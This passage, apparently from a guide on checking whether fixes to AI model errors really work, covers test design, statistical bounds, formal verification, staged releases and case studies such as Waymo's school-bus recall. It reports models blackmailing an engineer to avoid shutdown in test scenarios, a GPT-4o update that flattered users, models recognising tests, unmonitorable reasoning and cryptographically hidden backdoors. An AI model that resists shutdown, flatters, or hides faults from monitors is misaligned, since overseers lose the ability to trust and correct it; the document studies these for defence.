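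Supplying the fact in the prompt is clearly better in this comparison, although the model still got only about a third of the consequences right. It also requires control over the software around the model. A company that publishes a model's weights can't make everyone who downloads them add a search, so a correction has to be in the weights to reach those users. Removing information also requires changing the weights, since a document in the prompt leaves the old fact in the network. A careful edit may be worth trying for a handful of such corrections, but the evidence favours keeping a steady stream of new facts outside the model.

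## Verifying that a fix worked

The apparent success of a fix depends heavily on who tests it and how. AlphaEdit, for example, did far better in its developers' test than in another group's. This applies to instructions, retrieval and retraining as much as to edits. The engineer runs the test set on the old and new systems on the same day, so that the effect of a change in the search results or an update by the provider isn't mistaken for an effect of the fix.

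### The order of checks

The checks start with the original failure and then cover cases less and less similar to it. The early checks take minutes, and if the fix fails them, the rest aren't worth running.

| Check | Example | False success it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original case | "Who is the UK's prime minister?", many times, with the saved settings | The error is only rarer, or the fix never reached the live system |
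| 2. Reworded cases | "Who runs the British government these days?" | The model has learned one sentence |
| 3. Consequences | "Who chairs the UK cabinet?" | The new fact is cut off from everything that depends on it |
| 4. Near neighbours | "Who was prime minister in June 2025?" | The model now writes "Burnham" everywhere |
| 5. Unrelated behaviour | Arithmetic, code, questions it should decline | The fix damaged something else |
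| 6. Long answers | "Write two pages on British politics since 2024" | The short answer is right, but the error comes back on page two |
| 7. Outsiders' tests | Whatever they think of | The engineer's tests and the fix share the same blind spots |

Average accuracy is not enough for the fifth check. If the old and new models each answer 8,000 of 10,000 unrelated questions correctly, the fix may have changed nothing, or it may have broken 300 answers and repaired 300 others. The engineer therefore compares the models question by question and reads the answers that got worse. Some answers will change by chance, so it helps to run the old model twice and count the answers that differ.

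The sixth check matters because short tests can miss nearly all of a fix's failures. When Yang and colleagues tested the editing method GRACE on Llama 2, its success rate was 98% in the usual editing test but 1% when the model could keep writing until it stopped on its own, mainly because the model added false information after the right answer.

For the last check, the testers should know what the system is for but not what the engineer changed. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice run of this kind of work. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who had not been told about it to investigate. An engineer could also give the testers the old and new versions without saying which is which, so that they have no reason to test the new one less rigorously.

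### How many clean tests are enough

Before the fix, the model named the wrong prime minister in 12 of 20 attempts. Suppose it now gets all 20 right. The error is clearly rarer, but if it still occurred in one attempt out of ten, there would be a 12% chance of 20 right answers in a row (0.9²⁰). To find out what a clean run rules out, look for the failure rate p at which n clean tests would happen only 5% of the time:

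(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A bound of 1 in 100,000 may still be too weak. If users ask ten million such questions a day, it allows 100 wrong answers a day.

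A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% takes about 470 tests in total with no further failures. If the engineer repairs the failure instead, restoring the 1% bound takes 300 new tests without a failure. Rerunning the original 300 isn't enough, because the engineer fitted the fix to them.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 answers, but if the model always fails on some wordings and never on others, the repeats add no information, and the bound is about 10%, as it would be for 30 tests. Errors that the grader misses also raise the bound, but only slightly. With a grader that catches 81% of errors, like Obeso and colleagues' web-search checker, 300 answers without a detected error give a bound of 1.2% instead of 1%.

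### Tests from the wrong distribution

These bounds apply only to questions like the ones in the test. Suppose each of the engineer's 300 tests starts a new chat, but 5% of real questions come late in a long conversation. If the fix fails on 40% of those late questions, the real failure rate is at least 2%, twice the 1% upper bound from the tests. More tests in new chats would not reveal this.

The damage can be put into a formula. If the tests leave out a share s of real use, and the bound for the rest is u, then the most that anyone can conclude is:

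overall failure rate ≤ (1 − s)u + s

Here that gives 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. More tests of the same kind can bring it closer to 5% but not below 5%, because every untested question could be a failure.

Tests drawn at random from real conversations are much better than invented ones. But users may change what they ask once the system improves, and past conversations can't include questions about later events.

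### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Few teams can run 300,000 tests and grade every answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A prompt that produced a right answer may have had one chance in 10,000 of producing the wrong one. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they use it as follows:

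1. Find the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000. If the failure is one specific piece of text, the probabilities that the model assigns to its words give p in a single run. Otherwise, sample many answers and count the failures.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
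4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. The score at that point gives a forecast for the riskiest of the n prompts.

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. If the line holds, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this made-up example the factor is two-thirds. The first two rows come from testing, and the other two are forecasts:

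| Prompts | −ln p for the riskiest | Its chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure at all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, mostly with prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72% over a wider range of test sizes. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

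Even an accurate forecast for the riskiest prompt is not enough, since small risks add up. The chance of at least one failure among n prompts is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing, the result is 86%, although no single prompt looks alarming.

The experiments did not cover factual errors. The method should suit a known wrong answer such as "Keir Starmer", whose probability can be read directly from the model. Invented answers can take any form, so estimating their probability requires repeated sampling, which needs much more computation. In a test of repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 answers per prompt, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time. The forecasts also depend on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and the researchers never extrapolated by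 more than a factor of about a thousand. Most importantly, the forecasts rely on test prompts and real prompts coming from the same distribution. If they don't, a forecast is no more reliable than a bound calculated from the same test prompts.

### Passing a test without losing the fault

Training on cases that resemble the test can also create a mismatch between test and use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. This is misconduct rather than a factual error, but checking that a fix worked raises the same problem.

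The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three such scenarios:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with replies that reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
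| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two fixes do equally well on this test, but their results differed on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, whereas training on cases like the test did not improve results on audits of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

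Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the blackmail test, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. The two released models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

A trivial change to the test also affected the results. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. A developer who tested only with the name Claude would have underestimated the problem.

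An engineer fixing factual errors can test the fix by holding back a whole type of question from training, not just some wordings. For example, if the training examples teach a model not to invent scientific papers, the test should include court cases and song titles. If the model still invents those, it has learned something about papers but little about recognizing when it doesn't know an answer.

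Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes more broadly that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment is an encouraging exception, but Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their best methods work. They also point out that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail test doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

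Research on "unlearning" gives another reason to doubt a fix that passes its tests. Developers sometimes train a model to lose certain knowledge, and afterwards it fails every question on the subject. Researchers have often recovered much of that knowledge with brief retraining. To check that they aren't just reteaching it, they can retrain the model on half of the removed facts and test it on the other half. If it answers those correctly too, the knowledge was still in the weights and the model had only stopped using it.

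A suppressed error could come back, perhaps when another team fine-tunes the model for something unrelated. An engineer can check for this by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on harmless, unrelated examples and then rerunning the cases that originally failed.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra appears to do more often than its predecessor. A list of short factual questions with a scoring rule looks like an exam, and a model might abstain more carefully there than in a chat about someone's holiday. The engineer can ask the same questions in both settings and compare the error rates. A large difference means that the exam score is a poor guide to ordinary use. A small difference is weaker evidence that the score is a good guide, because the model may have recognised both settings as tests.

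### Proving a property for every input

A test covers one input at a time. In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, or to find an input that breaks it. For an image classifier, the region could be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, and the property could be that the label stays the same.

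Most verifiers work by passing bounds through the network layer by layer. Take a tiny network whose single input x lies between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The engineer wants to prove that y is always above zero. The simplest method is to work out a range for every unit. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This doesn't prove that y is above zero, because the range includes negative values. The range is too wide because the method treats the two units as independent, although one of them is always zero.

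A better method bounds each unit with straight lines that still depend on x. When x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and y is at least 0.5, which proves the property.

If the lines are too loose as well, the verifier splits the problem into cases. h₂ is off when x is zero or more, and h₁ is off when x is zero or less. In both cases, y is at least 0.5. Each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, the bounds usually settle many cases at once.

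No known method avoids this explosion for every network. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, using a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to compute this clause:

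clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result for each clause is 0 if all three of its parts are false and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up these results can reach a total equal to the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution (further units rule out inputs between 0 and 1). So a verifier that could always decide quickly whether that total is reachable would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

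This result concerns the hardest cases, and many useful networks are easier. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tracks what verifiers can handle. One of its standard problems is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Proving properties of these networks originally took seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The competition now allows under two minutes for each.

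*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that a tool can prove much about it. The largest network also appeared in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The number of ranked tools rose from seven in 2025 to thirteen in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, combines linear bounds with splitting.

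Results for a classifier of small photographs give a better idea of the difficulty. Its developers had trained it specifically to be robust and easier to verify, with a separate version for each size of change:

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Proven accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier proved that no change of this size alters the label. Making the second version withstand larger changes greatly reduced its ordinary accuracy.

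Verifiers can have bugs too, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and gives 10 for a right one. It also includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles whose answers the organisers know in advance. Rounding causes subtler errors, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. An input very close to the boundary can break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

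The main obstacle to formally verifying a fix for confident errors is stating the property to be proved, since nobody can write "this biography is true" as a set of inequalities. The hospital's screening networks are close to ideal because "escalate whenever the cord limit is below the floor" is already a statement about numbers in known ranges. They are also small, so a verifier could replace the 400,000 sampled requests with a proof.

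One VNN-COMP problem shows how much researchers can prove about a system that handles language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network of about 4,000 parameters sorts these lists into two classes, such as questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot and other questions. The researchers generate many rewordings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains their lists, treating each list as a point. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same class. A proof covers infinitely many points, but some of them may match no real sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

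### Faults that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a fault that no efficient test will reveal. The trainer tampers with a model using digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ.

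This theorem assumes that secure signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that the tester can only run the model. Someone who read the network might notice the part that checks signatures. Another version of the theorem applies to testers who can see all the weights, but it covers only certain simple learning methods that begin by drawing random numbers, which the attacker secretly replaces with specially chosen ones. It also needs stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve.

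The theorem matters to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because no amount of ordinary testing could rule out such a backdoor. It matters much less to someone repairing an honest mistake, because nobody hid that mistake behind a secret key and it caused trouble on ordinary inputs.

### Comparing the model before and after

An engineer with access to the weights can also compare the two versions directly, which may reveal changes that their answers do not. The easiest comparison uses the probabilities of the answers. Suppose the old model gave the right answer to an unrelated question with 95% probability and a wrong one with 5%, and the repaired model gives them 55% and 45%. At a temperature of zero both models answer correctly, so the question doesn't count as a regression. At a temperature of 1, where the software picks answers according to these probabilities,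 the error rate has risen ninefold. A standard measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is an answer's probability before the fix and q is its probability afterwards. In this example, D is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.55) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.45), or about 0.41. D would be zero if the fix had not changed the probabilities. An engineer can sort thousands of unrelated prompts by D and read the answers with the highest values first.

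For a more detailed picture, the engineer can run the original and fixed models on the same prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other, layer by layer. A well-targeted fix should produce large differences on the failing cases and small ones on unrelated prompts. Large differences everywhere are a good reason to test more widely, though they don't prove that the fix did harm. Sparse autoencoder features can help to interpret the differences, as they did in OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment.

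Such comparisons are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A repaired model might therefore write a sensible explanation while the process that caused the old error continues undetected.

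Activation patching is one way to look for that process. The engineer runs the repaired model on a case the old model got wrong, replaces the activations at one layer with the old model's, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer is still correct when the replacement happens just before the last few layers, those layers can correct it on their own. The earlier layers may well still retrieve the old answer, and the logit lens can help confirm this. In that case the fix probably hides the error instead of removing it, and the engineer should check whether a little more training brings the error back.

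## Watching for the error after release

Even after 3,000 tests without an error, the true error rate could still be 0.1%, and users will ask things that nobody tested. After release, the developer needs a way to notice if the error comes back, a rule for when to withdraw the fix, and an older version to return to.

### Releasing a fix in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and widens the release only if nothing has gone wrong. It helps to choose the threshold for withdrawal beforehand, because a team that has just finished a fix can easily explain away a few bad results.

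Suppose the fix should keep the error below 1 in 1,000 answers, and the first stage produces 10,000 answers on the subject. A fix that only just meets the target will give about 10 wrong answers, but chance could make it 5 or 15. If the developer withdraws the fix at 20 wrong answers, there is about a 0.3% chance of withdrawing it by chance. A fix with three times the permitted error rate has a 98% chance of being withdrawn. With only 1,000 answers, the expected number of errors would be one for the first fix and three for the second, too few to tell them apart reliably.

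Users report faults they can see, such as the overfamiliar tone of OpenAI's models. They are much less likely to report a confident error, because nothing in the answer suggests that it is wrong. To find these errors, the developer should also grade a random sample of real answers.

To return to an earlier version, the developer needs its weights and the system prompt, filters, settings and retrieval software that ran with them. The developer should save all of these, because nobody has tested the old weights with a new system prompt.

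### Asking the same questions every day

A fixed set of questions can reveal changes that no user reports. The blogger NinjaHawk (2026) used one in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* to check the common complaint that models get worse in the weeks after release. NinjaHawk first tried 2,336 questions on Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, so those questions would hardly have shown a slight decline. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and ran them every day with the same prompts and grading.

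Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more. In a separate trial, NinjaHawk swapped in the older Opus 5 and could not reliably distinguish the two models by their accuracy scores. Output length was a clearer signal. When NinjaHawk lowered the model's reasoning effort from high to low, accuracy fell by 8.3 points, give or take 4.5, while output tokens fell by 62%.

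An engineer watching for one repaired error can use questions that the model always gets right, although these were useless to NinjaHawk. If the repaired model named the right prime minister in all of several hundred attempts, a single later "Keir Starmer" is a reason to investigate. The answers also need checking, since an audit of 80 of NinjaHawk's questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions.

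### Waymo and the school buses

Self-driving cars combine learned parts, such as networks that recognise objects, with rules that programmers write, and errors can arise from how these parts interact. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described one such error in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo's cars already had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past the flashing lights and extended stop arm.

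The filing does not specify which of these parts are learned. The features for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the new release, so tests of those features alone might well have missed it.

Community Impact, a local newspaper, and Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, give the Austin school district's side of what followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* adds the incident in March:

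| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car slows for a school bus, then passes it. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports of a similar incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 November | The rollout begins, and Waymo assures the Austin district that updates are in place |
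| 17 November | The rollout ends. All 3,067 affected vehicles now have the fix |
| 20 November | The district has recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's assurance. It asks Waymo to stop driving at the times when pupils travel |
| 1 December | The district records a 20th violation |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for the 3,067 vehicles |
| December | Waymo tests two cars with seven of the district's buses for four hours. Two or three more violations follow |
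| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more buses. In the middle of the month, the district puts its total at 24 |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes a bus while children are boarding |

The recall put the defect and the fix on record with the regulator. It did not bring any cars in for repair, since they all had the new software by then.

Some cars did not receive the fix until 17 November, so the five violations after 5 November don't prove that it failed. In its filing, Waymo attributes 12 citations to the defect, the last on 14 November. The violation on 1 December is stronger evidence because every car had the fix by then. Either the fix was incomplete or the cars were passing buses for some other reason as well.

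The district's figures suggest that violations became rarer but did not stop. Violations averaged 1.5 a week up to 20 November. The next five occurred over about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week, though schools were closed for part of that time and the numbers are small. A proper rate would also need the number of buses the cars met, which NHTSA asked Waymo to provide for every vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believes the update made its cars better than human drivers at this task, but nobody can check that from a count of violations alone.

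### When the car asks and a person gets it wrong

The incident on 12 January had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The driverless car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there were no crashes.

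When the car was unsure, it held back and asked, which is roughly what developers want a chatbot to do. The wrong answer came from a person, so an engineer who looked only for a fault in the network would miss an important part of the cause. The network may also have contributed, since a car that recognised the signals with more certainty might not have needed to ask. Besides improving the network, Waymo could give its workers a better view of the scene, ask a second worker, or add a rule that keeps the car still while it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answers. The best choice depends on why the worker answered "No", which the preliminary account does not explain.

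In its request for information, NHTSA also defines the system under investigation broadly, to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. It asks how Waymo changes the screens its remote workers use.

The request also includes a question about what can lead Waymo to ground its fleet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school travel times, but Waymo refused because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. That pause would have been a partial withdrawal, in which a system keeps running except where it is known to fail. Waymo has used partial withdrawals for other faults. In 2026 it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for cars that entered closed construction zones, according to an NHTSA recall notice. Waymo has also tightened its weather limits because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, according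 to another NHTSA notice.

Both federal investigations into the school bus incidents are still open. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished rolling out the fix. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then, so this doesn't mean that incidents became more frequent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the regulator is keeping the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

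The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

### An update that passed its tests and flattered its users

OpenAI was much faster to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model agreed with users too readily. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Such agreement makes confident errors more likely, as the Oxford study of warm models found when users suggested wrong answers.

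According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

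The update had passed the checks that OpenAI relied on most. Its scores on standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically mention flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update.

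The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating, so a model that learned to win approval by agreeing would have looked better in the test. OpenAI thinks this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

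Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates. It also said that problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability could now block a release, even if the A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgement. Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress.

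### Right answers that turn wrong

Even an update that improves a model overall usually causes some regressions, which researchers also call negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the rate as:

negative flip rate = (old version right and new version wrong) / all questions

If an update corrects 80 answers out of 1,000 and makes 50 others wrong, accuracy rises by three percentage points, but the negative flip rate is 5%.

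Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted such flips in real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, each of five updated models failed 10 to 17 problems that the old version had solved. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, so each update lost at least 8% of the correct solutions. Each version answered only once, at a temperature of zero, so some flips may come from near-ties between a right and a wrong answer.

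*MUSCLE* (2024) found that negative flips were more common when the average improved only a little, with rates above 60% in some cases. Some of its tests scored summaries on a continuous scale, where even a tiny drop can count as a flip, so rates from those tests are hard to compare with the programming results.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. On MMLU-Pro multiple-choice questions that the old version had got right, the new version's low confidence predicted its errors well (AUROC 0.82 to 0.85). But a developer usually doesn't know which live answers the old version would have got right. On all questions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 to 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong.

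A developer who keeps the old version running could send it the riskiest questions. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the questions. In one test it recovered 29% of the broken answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but other tests showed no clear gain, because the old version also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. A company that depends on particular answers is probably better off rerunning its own cases on every new version before switching.

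### Old faults that fade and some that grow

Over a longer period, many known faults do disappear. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They repeated each study's setup, fitted a trend line to the results and compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with the original. They called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the effect was left:

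| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, making up citations, giving up a right answer when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinating about niche subjects, inventing names of software packages |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring the model's own writing when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

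In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says the traits that disappeared lasted an average of about 16 months after publication.

These results are a good reason to recheck any older finding before building a fix around it, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying faults have gone. The prompts came from well-known papers, so developers may have trained against those cases or very similar ones. The verdicts also describe a trend across models, so an "expired" fault can still be strong in a particular one. Praise that follows the user's preference has grown, even though OpenAI withdrew its flattering update more than a year earlier, so it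 isn't safe to assume that newer versions will solve such problems without further work.

Older models also stay in use. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, points out in the UA.News article that made-up references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people now write with language models, including older ones.

### Approving a change before anyone needs it

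OpenAI had to decide how much its testers' doubts mattered when it already had a finished update with good scores. A developer can settle such questions earlier, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for this in medical AI. A manufacturer normally needs to submit a new application to change a medical device in a way that could affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

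The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

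The last requirement addresses the kind of mistake that OpenAI made when it combined several changes that had each looked good alone.

A manufacturer might sell a model that checks images from four types of camera for diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues found that good calibration on the cameras a model already works with doesn't guarantee good calibration on a new one, so the manufacturer could plan in advance to retrain the model for a fifth. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 90% of cases in 2,000 fresh images from that camera, to be well calibrated on them, and to lose no more than one point of accuracy on any of the other four cameras. If the retrained model fails any of these requirements, the manufacturer keeps the old version in use.

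A plan can include only changes that the manufacturer foresees and that keep the device within its intended use. It would suit recurring repairs, such as adding a camera or adjusting a threshold after a hospital's patients change. If the model relies on a shortcut that nobody suspected, the repair may fall outside the plan and need a new application. Developers of general chatbots could use the same method for routine work such as replacing outdated documents, but pass marks would be harder to write for a product that people use for almost anything.
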